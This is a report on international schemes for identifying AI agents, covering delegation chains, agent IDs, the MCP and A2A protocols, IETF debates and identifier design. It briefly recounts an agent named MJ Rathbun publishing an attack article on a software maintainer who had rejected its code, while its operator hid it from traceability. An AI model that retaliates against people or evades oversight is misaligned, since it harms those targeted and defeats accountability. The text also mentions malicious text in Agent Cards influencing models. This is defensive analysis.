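# International coordination on identifying AI agents and their interaction protocols

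## Why an AI agent that acts across borders is hard to trace

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions to reach a goal someone else has set. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies to its user, an agent also acts on outside services. For example, it can search a supplier's catalogue, fill in an order form and pay. The exact boundary of the category is unsettled. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and set four tests instead of offering its own definition. A system had to do most of a task without constant human input, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three calls to outside tools on its own), change things in its environment rather than only converse, and handle instructions that leave details open.

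AI agents now use services in other countries on behalf of people and firms. When an agent harms a service, the service's provider often cannot find out which agent acted, who ran it, or whom to hold responsible. Schemes for identifying agents are meant to provide this information.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. They can be the same, as when a firm runs its own agent, or different, as when it pays to use someone else's. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent product. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or hires to do part of a task. A principal who lets an agent act delegates authority to it, and the agent may pass some of that authority on. The delegation chain is the whole sequence of these grants, from the principal down to the final action. Agent protocols,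 such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), are shared message formats and rules through which agents reach tools, services and one another.

An identifier is a name or number that picks out one thing within a scheme. Anyone can copy an identifier, so it proves nothing by itself. A credential is a signed statement about the holder of an identifier, which others can check. A registry is the record of which identifiers someone has given out, to whom and with what data. For a car, these are the number plate, the registration certificate and the licensing authority's files. The relying party is the service or agent that receives a request and must decide whether to trust it.

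### Four hundred wrong orders

In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian firm uses an agent to buy spare parts. A US company built the agent and runs it for customers on servers in Ireland, so the Brazilian firm is the principal and the US company is the operator. The agent delegates the purchase to a sub-agent run by a company in Singapore. The sub-agent places 400 orders for the wrong part with a merchant in Japan. The orders list a freight forwarder's warehouse as the delivery address and a buyer's name that nobody has checked. By the time the merchant notices, it has shipped many of the orders and wants to be paid.

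To get it, the merchant needs four links:

1. from the orders to the agent instance that placed them;
2. from that instance to its operator;
3. from the operator to the principal;
4. from the principal to a court that can act.

The merchant's own records are of little help in tracing an agent. Its server has logged an IP address, the number assigned to an internet connection, and perhaps a login token, a string that lets a program use an account without the password. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains the limits of both. IP addresses change, and several users can share one. A token works for a single service, so it cannot link an agent's actions at one merchant to its actions at another, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. The merchant may not even know that it dealt with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products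 they studied do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. This finding is based on public documents, not tests of the products, so actual behaviour could be somewhat better or worse.

Tracing an instance to its operator can fail even when the agent has a name and a public record. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, who had rejected the agent's code. Shambaugh could point to the agent's account, blog and code submissions, but he reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability to find out who is behind the machine". The operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine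 with its own accounts, and had rotated between models from different providers so that no single company could see all of its activity. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. This is one case, and the operator took some trouble to stay hidden. The companies in the merchant's case should be easier to find because they have customers and business addresses.

Finding the principal is also harder because the Singapore company's customer was another agent. The Singapore company's records lead, at best, to the US company, whose account records and Irish server logs lead to the Brazilian firm. The merchant therefore has to trace from instance to operator to customer twice, under different laws each time, and every further sub-agent would add another round. There may also be no record that a sub-agent existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024)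 observed that methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent were lacking.

The merchant cannot assess fault until it completes this part of the trace. The Brazilian firm may have given a careless instruction, the US company's agent may have picked an unsuitable sub-agent, or the Singapore company's software may have been defective. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for agents, an assessment of human negligence cannot begin until someone has identified the AI that acted and tied its actions to a human who sent it. An identifier alone is not enough. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an identifier can establish that an agent took part in an activity, while the kind of registration it proposes also ties the agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. Even then, the person identified need not bear the whole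 loss. Chan and colleagues note that a link to a legal person is useful when responsibility is shared, for example among an employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and their employer.

Even if the merchant learns the Brazilian firm's name, it still needs a court that will accept the evidence and whose orders the firm must obey. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's emerging system for tying agents to verified people, compares using an agent identity abroad to presenting a national ID card as a travel document. An identity verified by Chinese institutions does not automatically carry over to a European framework. That would require mutual recognition agreements between states or a mechanism independent of any one jurisdiction, and the study finds that neither exists for agents. Brazil and Japan, for example, have no such agreement today. Even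 with an identifier in hand, a state may need to ask another state which legal person stands behind it. The study predicts that states with a strong rule of law will have to refuse these trace requests from states without one, unless those states provide equivalent due process, and that the agent economy will split along that line.

### What identification is for

An agent's identity has uses beyond recovering a loss. An international scientific exchange on AI safety, which Singapore convened in May 2026, made "traceable identity" one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle combines unique, verifiable identifiers with non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. These let counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, investigators attribute actions to the right agent afterwards, and someone intervene when a system malfunctions or causes harm.

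The Japanese merchant would need verification before the first order and attribution after the last. Intervention might have kept the loss small, since a merchant that could reach the operator after twenty unusual orders would not have received 400. To intervene, the merchant needs a working contact and a way to say which instance is misbehaving, but not the Brazilian firm's name.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), digital identity writer Heather Flanagan separates several reasons for identifying an agent, including settling liability, protecting a service from malicious requests, and serving the agent better. Each requires different information, and some purposes may require no identification at all. To sue, a merchant needs the legal name of a person or firm. To decide whether to accept an order, it needs proof that the agent has authority to spend,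 which, as Flanagan observes, does not necessarily require knowing who gave that authority. To slow down a flood of orders, it only needs to see that they come from one source. To offer a catalogue in a form that software reads easily, it only needs to know that the caller is software.

This seems right, and it is a reason to oppose any scheme that requires full identification with every request. Such a scheme would collect a lot of information that most relying parties don't need, and it would reduce the privacy of the people behind the agents.

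### The proposal for agent IDs

Two 2024 papers with overlapping authors developed the idea of an ID for AI agents. In January, Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would show whether an AI agent was involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. They left three choices open: which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier, who should be able to see it, and whether it should point to a particular agent or only show that an agent took part.

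In June 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues) set out a fuller design. Each ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier refers to an instance, defined by a user and a history of interaction, so one person's chat session counts as one instance. The paper focuses on instances because two copies of the same product can behave quite differently if users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies a particular Boeing 747, not the model. The identifier could be a code for the system, shared by all its copies, followed by a code for the instance. The attributes could include documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

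That last attribute would help with sub-agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user sets an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several AI companies. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that links to the original agent's ID, and the telephone company stores that ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police go to the companies that run the sub-agents and follow the links up to the user. The merchant's trace could run the same way, from the ID in its order log to the Singapore company, the US company's agent, and then the Brazilian firm's account.

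Four conditions must hold for a relying party to believe an ID: the ID must arrive unaltered, come from its stated author, and belong to the instance that presents it, and the relying party must trust the author. Chan and colleagues argue that existing technology, such as encrypted connections and digital signatures, can largely secure the first three, but they set trust aside. Within one country, a regulator might supply that trust. But when a merchant in Japan has to decide whether to believe an ID issued by a company in Singapore, cryptography can confirm only that the company issued it.

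The same paper acknowledges several limits of IDs. In the scam case, the police could instead ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so IDs might only save time. (The saving could be larger across borders, where the providers' records are also abroad, but the paper does not examine this.) Users can avoid IDs by choosing a company that does not issue them or by running an agent themselves, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. They can also lend an ID to someone else, or break the link between a parent and its successor by copying the inputs of one instance into a new one. An attacker who presents another agent's ID can bring suspicion on an innocent user, so the paper says IDs should not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. An ID's attributes can also become outdated. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described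 it.

Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with agent IDs, especially where agents move large sums or contact people. They wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs, but suggested that a telephone company or a bank could require one because some users would rather go without.

Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish agent IDs from identity binding, though "ID" is often used for both. An agent ID identifies a particular instance of an agent and carries information about it. Identity binding verifies the identity of a legal person and links that person to the agent. The person's name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when needed. Chan and colleagues also note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them. A merchant in Japan, for example, would need to be able to recognise an ID issued in Singapore or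 the United States, which requires some agreement about who may issue IDs and who keeps the records.

Designers of such arrangements already borrow from the internet. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, models its registry on the domain name system, in which separate organisations set policy, run the registries and sell names to the public. Agent Community's *Why agents need names* argues that agents need readable names, just as the internet's machines did once IP addresses had connected them. Agent Community has an interest in that conclusion because it has applied to run a ".agent" domain.

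People compare coordination on AI agents with older regimes such as radio call signs, spectrum coordination and internet numbering, because in each of these, parties under different national laws have had to rely on common rules and records with no single government above them. A call sign is a string of letters and digits that identifies a radio station, and its opening characters show which country licensed it. Spectrum coordination is the procedure by which countries agree on their use of radio frequencies so that their stations do not interfere. Internet numbering distributes IP addresses from one global pool through regional registries.

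## What today's agent protocols say about who is calling

For the 400 orders to reach Japan, the US company's agent has to look up parts in a catalogue and then hand the purchase to another company's agent. Two open protocols cover these steps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a database or a supplier's catalogue. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent ask another to do a task and return the result. Both give much more information about the receiver of a request than about its sender, but the merchant needs to know about the sender.

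### How an agent reaches a tool

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. The AI application contains a client, and the tool sits behind a server. If a supplier offers its catalogue through MCP, the US company's agent uses it in four steps:

1. **Connection.** The client contacts the server's address and presents an access token if the server requires one.
2. **Description.** The client asks which tools are available. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a part number.
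3. **Task.** The AI model chooses a tool, and the client sends the tool's name with the inputs filled in.
4. **Result.** The server runs the tool and returns the output, such as prices and stock levels, which the client passes to the model.

Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a program on the same computer. The client used to open a lasting connection, the two sides exchanged opening information, and both then kept track of a session. This is awkward for a large service that spreads its requests over many machines, because whichever machine receives the next request needs the session record.

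The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 removes sessions and makes the protocol stateless, so a server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones. A client can also ask a server what it supports without the opening exchange. This was still the latest version in early September, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*.

The change removes little that helped servers identify callers. In the older versions, the client gave its name and version in the opening exchange, but these described a product and were self-reported. A session identifier let the server see that several requests belonged together, but it did not show who had sent them and was of no use once the session ended. To group requests, a server now has to rely on something else, such as the access token or an identifier that the application adds.

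The access token is therefore the best evidence an MCP server has about its caller. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account, and each token is supposed to work for only one service. But a token may stand for a user, an agent or a company in between. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose token accompanies a request when it reaches the system behind the tool. If the MCP server sends its own token, that system can identify only the server. In the merchant's case, the Brazilian firm's instruction passes through two companies' agents before it reaches Japan.

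### How an agent reaches another agent

Google launched A2A in 2025. In the spare parts purchase, the US company's agent is the A2A client and the Singapore company's agent is the A2A server. The exchange starts with an Agent Card, a file in which a provider describes its agent.

1. **Connection.** The client fetches the card from a standard location on the agent's website. It picks one of the addresses listed there and logs in by whatever method the card requires.
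2. **Description.** The card lists the agent's skills, such as ordering parts, and the kinds of input and output it handles.
3. **Task.** The client sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. For work that takes time, the server opens a task with its own ID, a current state and a history. A separate context ID groups related tasks.
4. **Result.** The client checks on the task or receives updates as the work proceeds. The finished product, such as a set of order confirmations, comes back as an "artifact".

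The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together on the basis of declared abilities and exchanged information, without having to reveal their plans or tools. This suits companies that don't want to show each other how their products work, but it also means that the Singapore company's agent could delegate work to a further sub-agent without the US company finding out.

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that launched in December 2025. MCP joined first. A2A had been a separate Linux Foundation project since June 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced its move on 27 August 2026. By October the foundation had 305 member organisations, including China's Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Sharing a foundation should make it easier to give the two protocols a common way to identify callers,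 but it doesn't provide one. MCP's working group on agents became an interest group on 16 October, according to Lane's *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* (2026).

### What an Agent Card proves

Version 1.0 of A2A sets the current layout of the card. Here is a short invented card for the Singapore company's agent, with the web addresses and signature shortened:

```json
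{
  "name": "Spare Parts Buyer",
  "description": "Finds and orders industrial parts",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Procurement Pte Ltd",
    "url": "procurement.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "agents.procurement.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
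  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "order-parts",
    "name": "Order parts",
    "description": "Places orders with merchants",
    "tags": ["purchasing"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{
    "protected": "eyJhbGci...",
    "signature": "QFdkNLNs..."
  }]
}
```

Only the publisher vouches for the name and version number. The name is a label the publisher chooses for the product, and another company could publish a card with the same name. The version number refers to a release of the agent, so every running copy of that release shares it.

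The provider field names the organisation offering the agent, which is the card's closest equivalent to an operator. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* notes that this field is optional. A2A also does not require anyone to check the name against a company register, so "Example Procurement Pte Ltd" could be a real company, a misspelling or an invention.

The interface address is backed by stronger evidence. When a client connects to it securely, a certificate authority (a company that browsers and other software trust for such checks) vouches that the server controls the domain. This rules out some impostors but does not establish which legal person is behind the domain.

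The signature shows whether anyone has changed the card since the signer approved it. The same card can be written with different field order or spacing, so the signer converts it to a standard form before signing it with a private key. A client converts the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A, version 0.3 added the signatures field and version 1.0 set the exact procedure.

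Signing protects cards against tampering. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that someone who could alter a card could send the client's requests to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. However, signing cards and checking signatures are both optional. A valid signature also proves only that the holder of a certain key approved the card, so the client still has to learn from somewhere else whose key it is. The foundation's guide tells developers to treat cards as untrusted input, partly because the text goes into an AI model's context, where malicious text could influence what the model does.

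No field on the card identifies an agent instance or a principal. The older layout in Google Cloud's documentation doesn't have one either.

The merchant has a more basic problem, because the card describes the agent that receives a request. The US company reads the Singapore company's card before handing over the purchase. If the merchant has an A2A agent, the Singapore company's agent reads the merchant's card before ordering. The merchant gets no card in return, so it learns about its caller from the login method it requires, and even a good login may identify only the nearest company. API7, which sells software that manages traffic between services, points out in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that the authenticated caller might be a coordinating service, while the business action is for a user elsewhere.

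### Payment protocols and China's AIP

The card networks have stronger reasons to identify callers because they handle fraud and disputed payments. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, a Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key that Visa provides. The agent can also send data that help the merchant recognise the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from the same year, registers agents and replaces the customer's card number with a token tied to a particular agent.

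The table compares what a merchant can learn about the sender of a request under three of these protocols.

| Protocol | Software | Instance | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Name and version, on the client's word | No | Only through an access token | Only if the token stands for the principal |
| A2A | No standard field for the caller | No; task and context IDs identify work | Only through the login | Only if the login stands for the principal |
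| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent, shown by its signature | No | Through Visa's records | Optional data about the customer |

A card payment also protects the merchant in a different way. The bank that issued the card knows its customer, so the merchant may get paid without learning the buyer's name. But the cardholder need not be the principal. In the spare parts case, the card could belong to the US company or the Singapore company, which would then have to recover the money from its own customer. And a card network can't help a merchant that ships goods first and invoices later.

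China's Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) instead relies on identity codes for agents. A merchant can use the code to tell which software it dealt with, but not which copy, unless the registry gives each copy its own code. Either way, a merchant in Japan can trace the code to an operator or principal only if the registry has recorded one and will share that record.

### The IETF's attempt at a common layer

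Some engineers want the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to standardise part of what MCP and A2A leave out. The effort grew out of a side meeting that Jonathan Rosenberg and a colleague held at the IETF's Montreal meeting (IETF, *Agentic AI communications*, 2026). In a July draft, Zaheduzzaman Sarker (2026) lists the gaps, which include the lack of a defined way to find agents across organisations and of delegation chains that others can verify cryptographically. Sarker supports new IETF work on agents, so he has a reason to stress the gaps, but his description matches the protocols' features.

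On 23 July 2026, at the IETF's 126th meeting in Vienna, participants discussed whether to form a working group called agentproto. The speakers in favour came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Alibaba and Cisco. The proposed charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), makes a good case for giving an agent an identity separate from its user's. A service could then block the agent without blocking the user, give the agent fewer permissions than the user has, and tell their actions apart in its records. The US company, for example, could shut down one faulty purchasing agent while the Brazilian firm kept its account.

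Agentproto's charter leaves agent identity to an existing group, WIMSE, and authorisation to the OAuth group. It also excludes discovery, which a separate proposed group, DAWN, would cover. Agentproto itself would produce a protocol for communication sessions and a framework explaining how all the parts work together.

The chairs took eight non-binding shows of hands, which the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record in draft form:

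| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
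| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The votes for a group and against its scope are easier to reconcile given the wording on the slides. Participants voted on forming a group with a charter "based on" the draft, which left room to change it. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, also warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete". Still, 124 to 38 is a clear rejection of the scope as written. The last two rows should worry the proponents as well, since many more people offered to work on documents than to build the protocols. (The implementation question came up only during the session, and fewer people answered it.)

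### Sessions or context?

Much of the disagreement was about the session protocol. Its proponents wanted a new layer below protocols such as MCP and A2A and above the connections that carry their data. One of their examples was a business trip in which the user tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. By then, several agents at different companies may have made bookings, and each has to work out which task the change refers to. The proponents argued that MCP, A2A and other frameworks each handle this in their own way, so agents built on different ones won't work together well.

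Maxwell Gerber asked how the new layer would work with MCP, which was about to remove its own sessions. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild them on an IETF protocol when both already handled sessions and context at scale. Others doubted that the problem belonged in a protocol at all. Mark Nottingham asked why it was better to solve it there than in the programs at each end, and Richard Barnes noted that established protocols such as those for web pages and email have no way to pause and resume. Rosenberg replied to such objections that MCP's difficulty supporting sessions at large scale showed the need for a new protocol.

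I̶n̶ the end the more promising idea was Ted Hardie's.

He suggested describing the work as passing context across trust boundaries, rather than in terms of sessions. A trust boundary is the point where a request leaves one organisation's control and enters another's, and context is the information that ties a request to the larger task it belongs to. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has a context ID that agents can share, and Brian Trammell proposed that the IETF could define what such an identifier means and how agents should pass it on. Trammell had noted earlier that companies already attach tracing identifiers to requests between their own programs, but that this works only in closed environments.

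If a shared context ID travelled from the Brazilian firm's instruction through to the 400 orders, the Japanese merchant could see that they all belonged to one task, and each company could look up the same ID in its records. Adding proof of authority is harder. Stephen Farrell said that authorisation information would build up at each hop, and he was concerned that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. He wanted the group to wait for a working demonstration. The Brazilian firm also may not want every company along the way to know its name or its plans. Nicholas Jones suggested passing on what the requester intends without necessarily passing on who the requester is.

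### Credentials that expire

Naveed Ihsanullah raised the objection that matters most for liability. The charter promises auditable records, but sessions end and credentials expire, and an audit is useful only if it can establish who was responsible for the agent. The charter leaves identity to WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials, he said, serve a program while it runs and do not name a durable owner. He asked whether the group would list durable ownership as a gap or assume that someone else was handling it. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would cover ways to designate an agent's owner for legal liability. The minutes record no direct answer to either question.

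Ihsanullah's objection seems right, although expiry alone is not the problem. If the merchant keeps a signed credential, it may still be able to check the signature months later if the public key is still available. But the credential might name an account or a running program at the Singapore company, and by the time the merchant complains, that company may have closed the account, moved the agent to another customer or sold the business. Someone has to keep a dated record of who was responsible for the agent on the day of the orders.

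The proponents kept working after Vienna. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), an August draft, derives requirements for agent identity and authentication, among other subjects. The agenda for the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco included a session on a separate proposal for auditing and listed agentproto as related work. The listing does not show that agentproto had become a working group. The IETF's page for it read "Not chartered yet" in early July, before the Vienna session, and approval of a charter was still unconfirmed in December 2026.

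### What the merchant could learn

If the Singapore company's agent filled in an ordinary order form on the merchant's website, the merchant would learn nothing from MCP or A2A. These protocols might have carried the request between the other companies, but the merchant was not part of those exchanges.

Suppose instead that the merchant takes orders through its own A2A agent, requires a login and keeps its records. It can connect the orders to a set of tasks and to the account that placed them. This helps it stop a flood of orders, but doesn't link the orders to a particular instance, because several copies of the agent could share the account. The link from instance to operator depends on what the merchant checked when it opened the account. If it verified the Singapore company's business registration, it has a company to contact, but if it accepted just an email address, it may have very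 little to identify the operator.

From there the merchant depends on the other companies' account records. Neither protocol requires those companies to keep the records or show them to a merchant in Japan, or determines which court could order them to do so. A common context ID would speed up the search among companies that cooperate, but would help little if one refused.

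## Choosing what an agent identifier should name

If every order the Japanese merchant received had carried an identifier, that identifier could have named the AI model behind the purchasing agent, the company in Singapore that ran the agent, or one of several things in between. The choice determines what the merchant can do with the identifier and how soon it goes out of date.

### Seven candidates

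The purchasing agent starts with a model, a trained AI system whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Singapore company builds a product, Spare Parts Buyer 2.1.0, on the model. A deployment is the product with one set-up, including its tools, spending limit and system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). Each running copy of a deployment is an instance, and a session is one continuous exchange between an instance and whoever is using it. An identifier could also name the operator or the principal.

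| What the identifier names | What the merchant can do with it | How long it lasts | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refuse models with a known fault | Until the developer changes the weights | New weights, or a switch to another model |
| Product | Block a faulty release | Months or years | An update under the same name |
| Deployment | Hold one set-up to agreed limits | Until someone edits the set-up | A changed prompt or new tools |
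| Instance | Stop one copy and list what it did | Seconds to years | Copying, or a move to another host if the identifier depends on the machine |
| Session | Group the requests in one exchange | Minutes or days | Tasks that split among sub-agents or merge |
| Operator | Complain, claim money or block all its agents | Years | A sale of the business, or a false name |
| Principal | Check authority to buy, and bill the buyer | Years, though the authority may end sooner | Several principals sharing one agent or account |

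*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that someone has delegated to it. A credential for one of these can be useless for another. For example, a certificate for a running process shows that a trusted program is connected. But an attacker can add instructions to the prompt without changing the weights, the process or the certificate. A merchant could then receive wrong orders from an agent with a valid identifier.

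### Unique and partial identifiers

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give a formal test of whether an attribute can serve as an agent's identifier. Take a domain, such as one marketplace, and call the set of agents in it E. Write a(x) for the value of attribute a for agent x. The attribute is a unique identifier if it meets two conditions:

- a(x) has a value for every agent x in E;
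- a(x) ≠ a(y) whenever x and y are different agents.

Any other attribute a is a partial identifier if at least two agents in E share one of its values, that is, if |{x ∈ E : a(x) = v}| > 1 for some value v.

One example is the model hash, a short code computed from the weights. AgentX and AgentY come from the same release, so both have the hash 0x9af4. If the Singapore company runs 200 copies of its agent, the hash narrows the merchant's search to those 200, plus any other company's agents with the same weights. The merchant can use the hash to refuse agents from a faulty release, but not to find the copy that placed the orders.

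The test takes E as given, so it can show whether an identifier fits a chosen unit but not which unit to choose. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the 200 copies are 200 agents or one. If they count as one, and nobody else uses those weights, the hash distinguishes that agent from others.

Ramil and colleagues use decentralised identifiers (DIDs) to identify each agent uniquely. An agent's controller creates a DID from a cryptographic key without asking a central issuer. They argue that only DIDs can guarantee uniqueness for software that people copy and retire quickly on platforms with no shared registrar. This is too strong, since a long random number will also do. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, gives each agent such a number and stores the agent's details in a central database as well as on a blockchain.

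### When someone copies an agent

An agent is mostly files, and there are several ways to copy it. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes copying the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, and the whole conversation so far. Someone copying the agent might also take the private key it uses to prove its identity. The original and the copy could then both produce valid signatures, and a merchant could not tell them apart. A copied model does not come with another agent's key, as Ramil and colleagues note, but a copy of an entire running program may well include one. Operators can also share keys on purpose, as when sub-agents use a parent's key in China's system.

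Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of instances without tying them to hardware. A chip that never releases an instance's key would tie them, but the key would stay behind if the operator moved the agent to another machine. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft posted with the IETF, separates the identifier from the key. An "attester", usually the company that runs the agent platform, assigns each instance an identifier that stays the same for the instance's lifetime, even if its key changes. After a move, the agent needs only a new key, but everyone depends on the attester to make sure that the old copy has stopped.

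It is also unclear when an agent that gets new weights, then a new prompt, then new memories becomes a different agent. *How to Count AIs* compares this puzzle to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks sailors replace one by one. A registry can avoid the question by keeping the identifier and updating the description. Under McGuinness's draft, an instance that switches to a new main model keeps its identifier but needs fresh evidence from the attester before it can obtain more access tokens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes that model developers signal material changes, such as fine-tuning, so that the companies deploying agents can have them attested again. However, McGuinness's draft has no field for the system prompt, so a new prompt could leave the evidence unchanged.

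A convention could also settle how to identify copied and merged agents. If an operator copies an agent in the middle of a task, each copy could get a new identifier and a record of its parent. An agent that takes over tasks from two others could list both as predecessors. A merchant tracing an order would not need to decide which copy is the original.

### Software or instance?

A company that registers an application with an OAuth service gets a client identifier for it. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the assumptions behind these identifiers in a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting in November 2026. Flanagan writes that people have not always been precise about whether they mean a piece of software or one instance of it.

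The question of what an identifier should name is older than AI agents. Richer (2010), in *oauth-instance*, proposed two extra parameters for telling apart copies of the same client. The IETF's minutes (2026) of a June 2026 OAuth meeting mention an "instance identifier separate from class identifier" and record the question of whether WIMSE's identifiers for running programs would be enough for agents. At a WIMSE meeting two days later, presenters argued that agents are such programs and need stable, verifiable identifiers (IETF, 2026).

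In practice, a client identifier names the software. In *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients*, McGuinness imagines a copy of a product called planner-agent that uses a valid token to take 80,000 customer records. The log shows which product acted and for which user, but the vendor can't tell which of its thousands of copies it was or whether another copy had started it. The vendor may have to shut the product down for every customer. If the token had also named the individual copy, the vendor could have cut it off and checked others with the same parent.

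*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, also favours identifying individual instances. It advises organisations to give agents persistent IDs that distinguish instances, not just types or models, so that investigators can tell which of several identical copies took an action. This advice is for systems controlled by a single organisation, which can require the IDs and read all the logs. The report also points out that harm can emerge from many individually reasonable actions. Investigators can't use IDs to find a culprit in such cases, because the whole group of agents is responsible.

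Instances seem to be the right unit for finding and stopping a faulty agent, but people disagree about what an instance is. Chan and colleagues count a single chat session as an instance. McGuinness's blog post counts the running program and excludes user sessions, while McGuinness's draft allows a session, a task or a running program.

The difference matters if one program at the Singapore company serves ten customers at once, including the US company acting for the Brazilian firm. With an identifier for the program, the merchant could stop the flood of orders but couldn't tell which of the ten customers they came from. An identifier for the session would single out the right customer, but ending that session might leave a faulty program running. The Singapore company therefore needs to record which customer each task was for. Reid and colleagues list the lack of such records among the reasons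 investigators may identify an agent but not find its principal.

### Sixteen million numbers

Identifying every instance of an agent needs many distinct identifiers. Aircraft transponders broadcast a 24-bit address, which allows 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 values. That is plenty for aircraft, which fly for decades and normally keep their address until they change their country of registration.

McGuinness's post gives the example of a firm with 1,000 agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day. That makes 5,000 new instances a day, or about 1.8 million a year. If each instance took one of the 16,777,216 aircraft addresses, the firm would use them all up in about 3,355 days, a little over nine years. A thousand such firms would do it in just over three days.

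Reusing numbers would fix the shortage. If each sub-agent ran for ten minutes, only about 35,000 would be running at any moment. But a number in the merchant's March records might belong to a different agent by April. McGuinness's draft therefore forbids attesters from reassigning an identifier that an audit may still need.

Longer numbers are a better fix. *TessIndex* uses 96 bits, which gives about 7.9 × 10²⁸ values and can be written in 20 letters and digits. The thousand firms would take about 43 billion billion years to use them all. They could also choose numbers at random without consulting each other. The chance of any repeat among n random numbers from a pool of N is roughly n²/2N, as long as the result is small, so after a thousand years the chance would be about 1 in 48,000. With 24 bits, a single firm choosing at random would more likely than not have a repeat on its first day.

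Longer numbers don't keep the records accurate, though. The thousand firms would create about 1.8 billion records a year. At one kilobyte each, the records would fit on an ordinary hard disk, but someone has to make sure that each one shows who ran the instance, which model it used and when it stopped. If just 1% of records needed five minutes of a person's time, the work would take 1.5 million hours a year, or about 850 full-time staff. Most of it would concern instances that had stopped long before anyone asked about them. McGuinness argues against registering every instance as a separate client partly for this reason.

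Aircraft registries have an easier job because aircraft are expensive and last for decades, so an owner can't cheaply discard one with a bad record and start again with an identical one. An inspector can also check the serial number on the aircraft against the file. Much the same is true of ships and of many of the radio stations that use call signs.

An agent costs almost nothing to start, may run for only seconds, and has no body to inspect. Even an inspector with the agent's weights could not read its goals from them. If merchants start refusing an agent, its operator can restart it under a new identifier, so a reputation attached to the instance is of little use. Operators are usually harder to replace than their agents, which is a reason to attach the international identifier to operators.

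### Letting operators number their own agents

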